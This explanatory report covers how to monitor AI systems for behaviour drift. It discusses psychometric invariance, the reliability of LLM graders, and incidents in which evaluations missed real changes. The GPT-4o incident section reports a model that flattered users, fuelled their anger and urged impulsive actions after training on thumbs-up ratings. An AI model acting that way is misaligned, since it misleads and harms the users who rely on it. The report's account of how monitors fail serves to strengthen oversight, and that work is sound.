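Keeping the measure unchanged does not guarantee invariance either. Kolen cites a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. It became easier, presumably because the news covered acid rain more, not because pupils had become better at science. A benchmark question could similarly become easier for a model if its answer appeared in the training data.

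### Item response theory and the ceiling

The factor model's straight line is a poor fit for items with only two outcomes, because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1. *Item response theory* uses an S-shaped curve instead. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a system with level θ gets an item right, or that its answer meets a criterion, is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The *difficulty* b is the level at which the probability is 50%. The *discrimination* a determines how steeply the curve rises there. Even a mildly flattering system will usually meet a flattery criterion with a low difficulty. If only the difficulty changes between two dates, the DIF is *uniform*. If the discrimination changes, the DIF is *non-uniform*, and its size depends on the level.

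The theory also gives a formula for how much an item contributes to an estimate of the level. In this model, the item's *information* is

I = a² × P × (1 − P).

An item's information is greatest when the level equals the difficulty, where P is 0.5 and the information is a²/4. A test's information is the sum of its items' information. The standard error of the estimated level is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that sum.

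Suppose a test has 20 criteria, all with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0.

| Level θ | Chance of meeting each criterion | Expected number met | Total information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 | 11.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 19.1 | 2.03 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 19.95 | 0.11 | 3.0 |

When every item is much too easy, P is close to 1, so 1 − P and the information are close to 0. This is a ceiling effect. A rise in the level from 4 to 5 would increase the expected number of criteria met only from 19.95 to 19.99, whereas a rise from 0 to 1 would increase it from 10 to 16.4. The information is also close to 0 when every item is much too difficult. A test that checks only for extreme misbehaviour can therefore keep returning zeros while milder misbehaviour becomes more common.

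To solve this problem, the operator needs items with a range of difficulties rather than steeper items. Doubling the discrimination to 3 would quadruple the information at level 0 but reduce it by more than three quarters at level 2, because a steeper curve flattens out sooner.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used information to choose questions for each model as it improved during training. They first estimated the difficulty and discrimination of benchmark questions from the results of 102 other models. Their method then repeatedly picked the question with the most information at the model's current estimated ability. In a simulated training run on the HellaSwag benchmark, the most informative questions went from very easy at the start to very difficult at the end.

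They also tested the method on real training checkpoints from six models to see whether measured performance kept rising during training. With 10 questions per benchmark, the rank correlation between training progress and measured performance was 0.76, compared with 0.48 for an earlier way of selecting questions. With 460 questions, it was 0.97 compared with 0.88. These comparisons depend on the questions keeping their estimated difficulties. If a model had seen some of the answers in training, those questions would be easier for it than estimated, and its ability would appear too high.

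### Linking two versions of a benchmark

When a benchmark changes, evaluators can link the old and new versions by running the same systems on both. This assumes that the systems, rather than the items, have stayed the same. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined such a link for Time Horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. A system's time horizon is the time people take to do tasks that the system completes with 50% probability. Seven systems had results on both versions 1.0 and 1.1.

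Costa fitted the line

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon) + error.

If β is 1, every new horizon is the same multiple of the old one, apart from noise, and one correction works for all systems. The estimate was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), and leaving out one system at a time gave estimates from 1.126 to 1.275. At the central estimate, two systems whose horizons differ by a factor of 8 on the old version would differ by a factor of about 12 on the new one. An analyst who combined old and new results without linking the two versions could therefore mistake part of this wider gap for faster progress.

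Seven systems are too few to measure the stretching precisely. The slope would have to differ from 1 by about 0.25 for this design to detect the difference 80% of the time. Detecting a difference of 0.10 as reliably would take about 31 systems with the same noise and spread of scores. Evaluators might need fewer if they chose systems from across the whole range of scores. The fitted line treats the old horizons as exact, so noise in them may have made the slope too low.

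The result can also depend on the scale used for the scores. For six systems tested on both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 1.312 with raw percentages but 0.976 after a logit transformation, which stretches the ends of the percentage scale. The interval for the second slope, 0.793 to 1.159, is compatible with a simple shift, but also with a stretch or compression of more than 10%. Costa treats this comparison as a stress test because MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in content, answer choices and reasoning demands.

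### When many items shift at once

In translated benchmarks, DIF can affect a large share of the items. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and on general-knowledge questions in 7. For each language, they checked which questions were easier or harder than in English, after allowing for the language being harder overall. They used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages as linking items.

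On average, 48.3% of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8% of the general-knowledge questions showed significant DIF. The share reached 63% for mathematics in Swahili and Telugu, and 69% for general knowledge in Swahili. For questions with DIF, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by roughly 38 percentage points at the question's own difficulty level.

With so many shifted items, the assumption that most items are stable is hard to defend. A median can still give the right answer if the shifts in each direction balance, but not if most go the same way. Dhar and colleagues chose their linking items from the same results they then analysed, so the choice was not independent evidence that the items were stable. If all the linking items had become harder in Swahili by the same amount, the analysis would have counted that shift as part of the language's overall difficulty.

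Changes over time may affect fewer items than translation does, but evaluators can't assume this after a major update. The study also found that discrimination varied much more across languages than difficulty did. On the mathematics problems, agreement across languages, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. If discrimination also varies more over time, correcting only for changes in difficulty would leave changes in discrimination, and so in the test's sensitivity, uncorrected.

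### Response bias that looks like a stable trait

A model can give steady scores on a questionnaire because it favours one end of the scale regardless of the question. This *response bias* is easy to mistake for a stable trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) separates the two by comparing forward and reverse items. Agreeing with a forward item, such as "I worry about things", indicates more of the trait, while agreeing with a reverse item, such as "I keep my cool", indicates less.

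Suppose a model answers 4 to every item on a scale from 1 to 5. Its forward items suggest a trait level of 4, and its reverse items, once converted, suggest 6 − 4 = 2. With equal numbers of both, the estimated trait level is the midpoint, 3, and the bias is +1. A questionnaire with only forward items would give a score of 4 every month and make the model look consistently anxious.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. If traits cause most of the differences between respondents, those who score high on forward items should score low on reverse items before the reverse items' scores are converted. People showed this pattern, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits, but the models' correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81. The share of variation due to bias is (1 + r)/2, where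 r is the correlation, which gives 81% to 90% for models and 9% to 16% for people.

The bias also made questionnaires look reliable. Across 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks, internal consistency fell almost linearly as the share of reverse items rose (r = −0.95). Cronbach's alpha, a common reliability coefficient with a maximum of 1, was between 0.85 and 0.96 on measures with few or no reverse items, but around zero or negative on balanced measures. High internal consistency therefore can't show that a model has the trait in question, even if it recurs every month.

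More capable models had less bias, but they still had some. The average bias across the measures that allowed a comparison was 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones. The average human respondent had a bias of 0.09. The study compared models at one time instead of following them over months, so it does not show how often a change in a trait goes unnoticed. The models also answered questions about themselves or made choices, rather than grading other models' answers.

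An operator can still use the design. In a flattery rubric, half the criteria could give high scores for flattery and half for candour. A grader that favoured high numbers would raise scores on both halves, whereas a real increase in flattery would raise scores on the first half and lower them on the second. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier variant in which the response scale is reversed for half the items, but nobody has tested it. Reversing the scale for all items did not remove the problem.

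Balanced items do not guarantee that answers predict behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans. The scores were moderately reliable across different wordings, but they did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with it.

### Item response models of graders

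Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) also applied item response theory to LLM graders in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They treated four versions of a grading prompt as test items: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Their model gave each answer one underlying quality and each prompt its own discrimination and thresholds between scores. This tests invariance across versions of the prompt, but an operator could use the same model for scores from several dates.

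They reported two measures for seven graders. *Prompt consistency* is how much the spread of underlying quality within each score varies from one prompt to another (acceptable at 0.10 or less). *Marginal reliability* is the share of variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error (acceptable at 0.70 or more). No grader met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met both on three of four criteria for summaries, but on only one of five for conversations. All seven graders had low reliability, between 0.34 and 0.53, when judging whether a conversational reply was understandable.

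When the graders judged images, their reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores had correlations close to zero with human scores. High reliability here means only that the four prompts largely agreed about which images were better.

Choi and colleagues also measured the range of underlying quality between a grader's lowest and highest scores, and they call a grader "insensitive" if this range is wider than it is for human raters. However, the analysis estimates underlying quality from the scores and assumes its standard deviation is about 1. If a grader compresses all its scores into 3 to 5, the estimated thresholds can adjust to fit the compressed scores, so the range does not show how the grader would respond to a known change.

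Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used a related statistical model that estimates how severe each rater is and how difficult each criterion is. Because all the raters scored the same 1,600 summaries, the model can distinguish a strict rater from a weak set of summaries. In monthly monitoring, the fixed reference answers would serve as the shared items.

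Cong and colleagues looked at where ratings still departed from the model's predictions after allowing for severity and quality. When judging whether a summary was consistent with its source, 17 automated graders departed from the predictions by a large amount in 74.7% of ratings, compared with 50.8% for human raters. For coherence, the figures were 34.8% for the automated graders and 57.3% for the human raters. A criterion on which human ratings fit the model well may therefore be a poor linking item for an automated grader.

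### Too few models and too many conventions

Psychometric methods usually assume a large sample of separate people, but AI models are few and closely related. Zierahn and colleagues' 244 models came from only 49 families. If the families were equally large and models within a family correlated at 0.8, the sample would contain about as much information as 58 unrelated models. Costa cites simulations in which small, clustered samples of models gave unstable estimates for items and rankings. Meyer and colleagues add that it is unclear what should count as an individual model.

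An operator who follows one system can avoid part of this problem by analysing answers instead of models. A few hundred answers a month are enough to fit a simple factor model. But the factor then describes how answers differ within a month, which may not be how the system changes between months. With a strong halo effect, the factor may measure the grader's general impression instead of flattery, and it could still pass every test of invariance.

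The standards for passing these tests are also conventions. Researchers often accept the stricter model if one index of fit, the CFI, falls by no more than 0.010 and another, the RMSEA, rises by no more than 0.015. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* uses these limits for a children's dental questionnaire but says there is no consensus on the best indices or limits.

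Such limits do not show how much a violation would distort the result. It is more useful to convert the violation into units of behaviour, which the operator can compare with the smallest change that matters. If the intercept of one of the four flattery criteria shifts by 0.4 points, the average score shifts by 0.1. If each criterion has a loading of 0.5, this has the same effect on the average as a change of 0.2 units in flattery. A test on a small sample may still miss a violation that large.

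### Invariant but insensitive

An insensitive grader can pass every test of invariance. If grader A scores 4 + 0.1z in both January and June, with the same amount of error, it satisfies even strict invariance, because its loading is equally low in both months.

The size of the loading helps somewhat, but its unit is often arbitrary. Researchers commonly define one unit of the factor as one standard deviation of the level in the first group. A loading of 0.2 then means that the score rises by 0.2 points for each standard deviation of flattery. The operator still doesn't know how much flattery one standard deviation is, or whether it is enough to harm users.

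Answers with planted flattery can supply the missing unit, because the operator knows how much flattery each contains and can use those levels to estimate each criterion's intercept and loading. But the planted answers are fixed, so the operator cannot use them to tell whether the system has begun to flatter people in ways that none of the criteria cover.

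## Checking the same answers with a second method

An operator who has kept the old answers can compare them with the new ones to look for changes that the rubric does not cover. Suppose the system answered the same 200 prompts in January and June and got the same average flattery score both times. The operator can have a grader compare the two answers to each prompt, ask people to rate all the answers without knowing their dates, or have a script count features of the text, such as words of praise.

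### Why a comparison can show what separate scores hide

In a *side-by-side comparison*, the grader sees a prompt with both answers, unlabelled and in random order, and picks the more flattering one. If nothing has changed, the grader should pick June's answer about half the time. With 200 pairs and no ties, the operator has about an 80% chance of detecting a change if the true rate is 60%.

When a grader scores two answers separately, rounding can give them the same score and hide a difference between them, as in grader A's dead band. A grader that compares the answers directly can report any difference it detects without having to score either answer. Direct comparison doesn't help if the grader doesn't detect the difference.

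In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, both by scoring each answer separately from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two side by side. With separate scores, 59.8% of the pairs tied, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different numbers. With side-by-side comparison, 3.9% tied. Where separate scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, the comparison was 78.5% accurate. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that were missing from its separate scores.

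A test with planted errors gave a similar result. In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) paired a correct answer from a personal assistant with one that misused the user's history, for example by following a preference the user had since changed. Scoring each answer separately favoured the correct one in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%, while comparing the two directly favoured the correct one in 89.0%. Liu and colleagues warn that the direct comparison result doesn't show that graders can judge an answer on its own. That matters less when checking for change, because the operator has both answers.

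Some published figures make the gain from comparing answers, rather than scoring them separately, look larger than it is. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, cites an essay-grading result in which comparisons reached an agreement of 0.633 with human scores, against 0.021 for separate scores. The figures come from *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025), which used Llama-3.1-8B to grade English learners' essays. *LCES* also tested a better method of separate scoring, which grades each trait and combines the results.

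| Method | Agreement with human scores (weighted kappa) | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, basic prompt | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| Separate scores, trait by trait | 0.356 | 0.653 |
| Side-by-side comparisons | 0.633 | 0.712 |

Comparisons put the essays in only a slightly better order than trait-by-trait scores did, so much of the remaining gap in kappa must come from where each method placed the essays on the scale. With Mistral-7B, trait-by-trait scores had the higher kappa, 0.594 against 0.536. Landesberg also found that, in a stricter test that accounted for cost, comparisons did worse than separate scores at picking the best of four answers.

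### Order effects, inconsistent verdicts and style

Some graders favour the answer in a particular position, first or second. If the operator always showed January's answer first, this preference could look like a change in behaviour. Shibata and Miyamura had each pair graded in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. Reversing the order changed between 10% and 51% of verdicts, depending on the model and the set of essays.

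*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured such inconsistency with a test suite called Sage. Thirteen graders compared every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. The graders gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% to 28% of pairs when the answers came from six models of differing ability, and on 25% to 57% when all six came from one model. Monitoring is more like the second case, because successive versions of a system often write similar answers.

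Verdicts can also form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most consistent grader, but an average of 4.1 of its 30 verdicts per question would still have to change to rank one model's answers consistently. Contradictions between the two orders account for at least 3.75 of those, so circles added little. Having a grader write one rubric per question and use it for every pair reduced contradictions by 16%.

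Irrelevant style also sways side-by-side comparisons more than separate scores. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) took answers that a grader had judged worse and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of side-by-side preferences but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores. In another test, graders judged only how well answers followed formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair followed them equally well. The graders declared a tie in 2% to 7% of side-by-side comparisons, whereas separate scores tied for 85% to 93% of pairs. A comparison may therefore wrongly suggest that June's answers are more flattering than January's when they are only wordier.

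### No absolute level to chart

A comparison shows which answer is more flattering, but not how flattering either one is. June's answers could win the same share of pairs whether flattery rose from 1 to 3 or from 7 to 9. Shibata and Miyamura turn verdicts into scores using the S-shaped curve from item response theory, applied to the difference between two answers' underlying scores. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning, 2 gives 88%, 4 gives 98% and 6 gives 99.8%. If flattery keeps rising and the operator always compares new answers with January's, the new answers' share of wins approaches 100% and further change barely shows. Comparing each month with the previous one avoids this ceiling, but may miss a series of small steps.

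Converting the results to a fixed scale can even make changing behaviour look stable. Shibata and Miyamura give the weakest essay in a set the lowest score and the strongest the highest. If an operator rescaled each month's answers separately this way, and every answer became more flattering by the same amount, the scores would not change.

### Blind human rating

People can notice a change that no criterion describes, as some expert testers did before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update. But human standards drift too, as the votes on Chatbot Arena showed. So the operator should have people rate January's and June's answers together instead of comparing new ratings with stored ones. Hiding the dates keeps raters' expectations from affecting the ratings, and mixing the answers in random order spreads the effects of tiredness across both months' answers.

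Individual ratings are noisy. In the speech data that Uehara used, about 80 trained raters judged the fluency of English learners. The average correlation was 0.39 between two raters and 0.62 between one rater and the consensus. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Uehara estimates r at 0.371, which gives 0.75 for five raters and 0.86 for ten.

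Careful human comparison also takes a long time. Feng and colleagues recruited graduate-level annotators, who needed an average of 10.4 minutes per pair when one model had written both answers. At that rate, one person would need about 35 hours to judge 200 pairs. Different people judged each pair with the answers in opposite orders, and their verdicts conflicted on 33% of these harder pairs, compared with 25% for Gemini-2.5-Pro.

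People are better than graders at recognising some kinds of error and worse at others. In a study by Liu and colleagues, two annotators each recognised 94.4% of the answers that neglected a relevant preference, compared with 63.9% for the best grader reported. For answers that used information they should have ignored, the annotators averaged 56.3%, compared with 70.0% for the best grader. A change towards the second kind of error might therefore show up in a grader's scores but not in human ratings.

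### Counting something directly

A script can count words, refusals, expressions of praise or software tests passed. It applies the same rule every month, costs almost nothing to run and can process every stored answer. It can also pick up small differences that a grader's coarse scores miss. Uehara combined five measurements of learners' speech, such as the share of time spent pausing, and got a correlation of 0.764 with the consensus of human fluency ratings. Adding a language model's fluency score raised this to 0.818. The model often gave different speakers the same score, and the measurements helped separate them.

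But a count covers only what its rule describes. In the earlier example of a system trained to avoid compliments and superlatives, a count of praise words would fall even though flattery had risen. The keyword search for refusals described earlier missed nearly all the effects that a language-model grader found.

Even a count of tests passed can be wrong. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) studied code recovered from finished programs by a decompiler, which produces working logic but meaningless names. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the code with better names and comments, and a script put each version back into a program and ran its tests. At first, the rewritten code's pass rate appeared to be about 20 percentage points lower than that of the decompiler's output. But the script could not reconnect renamed functions and mishandled some comments, although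 the prompt had asked for both changes. After corrections, the decompiler's output passed in 77 of 125 cases and the rewritten code in 75.

### Agreement on ranking is not agreement on size

Asjad also had Claude Haiku 4.5 and one human rater score 20 pairs of original and rewritten code from 1 to 5. Neither knew which version was which. Both nearly always preferred the rewritten version, and their ratings of overall usefulness had a rank correlation of 0.77. But they disagreed about how much better it was.

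| Criterion | Human: original, rewritten | Grader: original, rewritten | Human gap | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 3.00, 4.25 | 1.30, 4.75 | 1.25 | 3.45 |
| Clear names | 2.05, 4.60 | 1.10, 4.65 | 2.55 | 3.55 |
| Clear structure | 3.65, 4.25 | 3.15, 4.50 | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| Useful comments | 1.45, 4.90 | 1.00, 4.85 | 3.45 | 3.85 |

For overall usefulness, the grader's gap was 2.8 times as large as the human's. Most of the disagreement was about the original code, which the grader rated 1.70 points lower than the human did.

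The study can't show whether the human's gap or the grader's gap is closer to the truth. The human had no experience of this kind of work and gave the same rating on a repeated item only 25% of the time. The grader came from the same company as the model that rewrote the code. Several experienced raters would be a better standard.

Rank correlation cannot detect a difference in how fast two graders' scores rise. Graders A and B, for example, put answers in the same order, but grader A's scores rise only a fifth as fast as grader B's. A grader that ranks answers exactly as people do may still give scores that barely change. To check the size of a change, the operator can compare the methods on answers with known amounts of planted flattery.

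### When the methods disagree

A second method can be insensitive or misleading too, so each combination of results has more than one explanation.

| Monthly score | Second method | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Change | The score is insensitive, or the second method reacts to something irrelevant |
| Flat | No change | The behaviour is stable, or both methods miss the change |
| Change | No change | The second method is insensitive, or the grader behind the score has drifted |

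Suppose the monthly flattery score stays flat, but a grader comparing January's answers with June's picks June's as more flattering 70% of the time. June's answers are also longer. To check whether length affects the result, the operator can lengthen some of January's answers without adding praise, add flattery to others, and have the grader compare both sets with the originals. If the grader picks the longer versions 68% of the time, length could explain nearly all of June's lead. If it picks them about half the time, and clearly favours the versions with added flattery, the monthly score has probably missed a real change. The added-flattery test matters most when the second method shows no change, because it shows whether the method could have detected one.

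Disagreement about individual pairs is weaker evidence, because it is common even when nothing has changed over time. Feng and colleagues checked whether a grader, comparing two answers side by side, preferred the one it had scored higher. When one model had written all the answers, the two methods matched on only 20% to 42% of pairs. Tied scores may explain part of the mismatch.

### When two graders agree

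If two graders make the same mistakes, the second adds little evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often graders wrongly judged the same pairs of answers. For n graders whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, they calculate the equivalent number of independent graders as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the same formula for judgments about whether one sentence follows from another.

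| Graders | Number | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

When all nine of Kohli's graders agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent graders with the same individual accuracy would have been right in 99.99% of such cases.

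A grader from another company can still make the same mistakes. On one benchmark, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one, so a weaker model can provide a more independent check, although it makes more mistakes. Sharing a model family increased the correlation on one dataset but not on another.

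A shared rubric creates a different problem, which these experiments did not test. If the rubric covers only opening compliments, two graders that follow it perfectly will both miss a system that overrates people's work. Human raters who use the same rubric may miss it too, so the operator should also ask them for an overall judgment in their own terms.

Shared errors also distort significance tests. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs and tested whether ten graders favoured one set of answers. In up to 28% of samples, the difference was significant only if they counted every vote as a separate observation. An operator with several graders should therefore combine their votes on each pair and count the result as one observation.

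## Cases where evaluations missed a real change

Incident reports describe changes that nobody planned, unlike tests in which a tester plants a fault or tendency to see whether an evaluation detects it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several about their own products, with dates, causes and some account of what their tests had shown. Neither company discloses whether language models graded the evaluations involved, so these reports are evidence about evaluations in general rather than about automated graders.

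### Word overlap and GPT-3's summaries

An older case involves a formula instead of a grader. Researchers have long scored computer-written summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much of a summary's wording also appears in a reference summary. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps. The score is twice the length of that series divided by the combined length of the two texts.

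| Summary | Shared words, in order | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor resigned on Monday | 4 | 8 / (5 + 5) = 0.80 |
| On Friday the city's leader stepped down | 2 | 4 / (5 + 7) = 0.33 |

The first summary gets the day wrong, yet its score is more than twice as high.

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3, given only a description of the task, with models trained on large sets of summaries. GPT-3's summaries scored about 7 points lower on ROUGE-L, on a scale of 0 to 100. But people most often chose them as the best, in 58% of cases for CNN articles and 57% for BBC articles. Style was probably not the only reason, because GPT-3's summaries also avoided the factual problems common in the trained models' output.

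An operator who had replaced a trained summarization model with GPT-3 would have seen the evaluation score fall while readers became more satisfied, because the score did not respond to the quality it was meant to measure. Low-quality reference summaries were part of the problem. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* that they had limited earlier studies and had even led researchers to underestimate human writers.

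### A flattering update and no test for flattery

OpenAI rolled out its flattering GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Before the launch, OpenAI had reviewed it in four ways:

- **Offline evaluations** covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
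- **Safety evaluations** focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users.
- **An A/B test** gave the new version to a small number of users and tracked their ratings, preferences and usage.
- **Expert testers** on the staff spent time talking to the model.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response. Two days of early usage and feedback made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

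No evaluation in OpenAI's launch process tracked sycophancy, so the good scores, which measured other qualities, couldn't show whether flattery was stable. An insensitive evaluation, by contrast, would have measured flattery but missed the change. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, because OpenAI did test behaviour and personality, and it concedes that its offline evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to catch the change. Putting a model deliberately made to flatter through the same review might have exposed the gap before launch.

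The A/B test had a different weakness. It relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training signal based on the same kind of rating. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, training on their ratings makes a model more agreeable and also improves its test results. The favourable result was therefore not independent evidence that the update was good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the rollback, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company's early assessment was that several changes may have combined to produce the sycophancy.

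The expert testers' unease looks in hindsight like the best warning OpenAI had, but OpenAI does not report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. If they have doubts about half of all updates, their doubts are only weak evidence of a problem.

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No falling score had revealed the change. A single mention was harmless, and the habit became hard to miss only over several generations of models. Few evaluators would have written a criterion for it in advance.

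A word count could measure one change in ChatGPT's writing once people knew which word to count. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. A training signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. Averaging over all responses would have heavily diluted the change.

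### Server faults that Anthropic's evaluations did not capture

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers even though the company had not released new versions. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers | Sonnet 4 |
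| A configuration error on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| A compiler fault in the step that chooses the next word or word fragment | Late August | The most probable choice sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

Users began to complain in early August. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It started investigating only late in the month, when they became more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations did not capture the decline, and its account suggests several reasons why, which correspond to different premises.

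Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a test scores only the final result, a mistake that the model repairs does not affect the score, although a user may notice it and lose time. For example, if a fault causes an error in 5% of the steps in a 20-step coding task, and the model repairs 90% of its errors, about 64% of tasks would contain at least one error (1 − 0.95²⁰), but only about 10% would fail (1 − 0.995²⁰). The fault would lower the score, but it would affect the user's experience far more.

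The change was also harder to detect because the routing fault affected only some requests. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers, that share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the affected answers were. If the fault lowered the success rate on affected requests from 80% to 60%, the overall rate would have fallen from 80% to 79.84% at first and to 76.8% in the worst hour.

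| Share of requests affected | Fall in overall success rate | Test answers needed per period for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | About 980,000 |
| 16% | 3.2 points | About 2,450 |

No ordinary evaluation could have found the fault this way in its first weeks. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

The evaluations may also have tested the wrong situations. Anthropic announced that it would start running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, to catch faults like the routing error. An evaluation that sends its prompts to a separate, correctly configured server cannot detect a fault in how user requests reach their servers, however sensitive its grader is.

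The fault affected some users more than others. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. On Amazon's cloud platform, the fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Some people therefore had a much worse experience than average while others saw nothing unusual, so user reports conflicted.

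Users' reports eventually revealed the problem. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, credits detailed community reports with helping to identify and isolate the faults. Anthropic's privacy rules limited staff's access to the failed conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

More direct tests of the software might have helped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a Hacker News comment by Mike Hearn about the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one component of a program at a time. Such a test could compare the faulty component's choices with the correct ones directly, rather than relying on finished answers to show the difference. It might still have missed the fault, which appeared only under some conditions and could vanish when engineers switched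 on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The episode also shows that a model's behaviour can change even when its file does not. In 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic had answered complaints about Claude 3 by pointing out that every server loaded the same frozen file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Clinton may have been right about Claude 3, but a year later all three faults arose outside the model file.

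Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that more reliably distinguish a working installation from a broken one. The broken installation serves as a positive control. Its fault occurred naturally, which avoids the concern that a planted fault might be unrealistic. A test tuned to these three faults may still miss a different one.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users made a second series of complaints, this time about Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that they described very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they used. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three separate changes.

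| Change | In effect | What Anthropic's checks showed before release |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| Deletion of old reasoning from resumed sessions, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | No problem found |
| Limit on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing |

**Reasoning effort.** Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that it appeared to have frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium. Its evaluations registered a loss, which Anthropic mistakenly treated as small enough to accept. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent.

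An average over test tasks can understate what some users lose. If medium effort lowered the success rate by 1 point on 90% of tasks and by 20 points on the hardest 10%, the average would fall by only 2.9 points. Someone who works mainly on hard tasks would see a drop much closer to 20 points. Anthropic does not report results by difficulty, so this is only one possible explanation.

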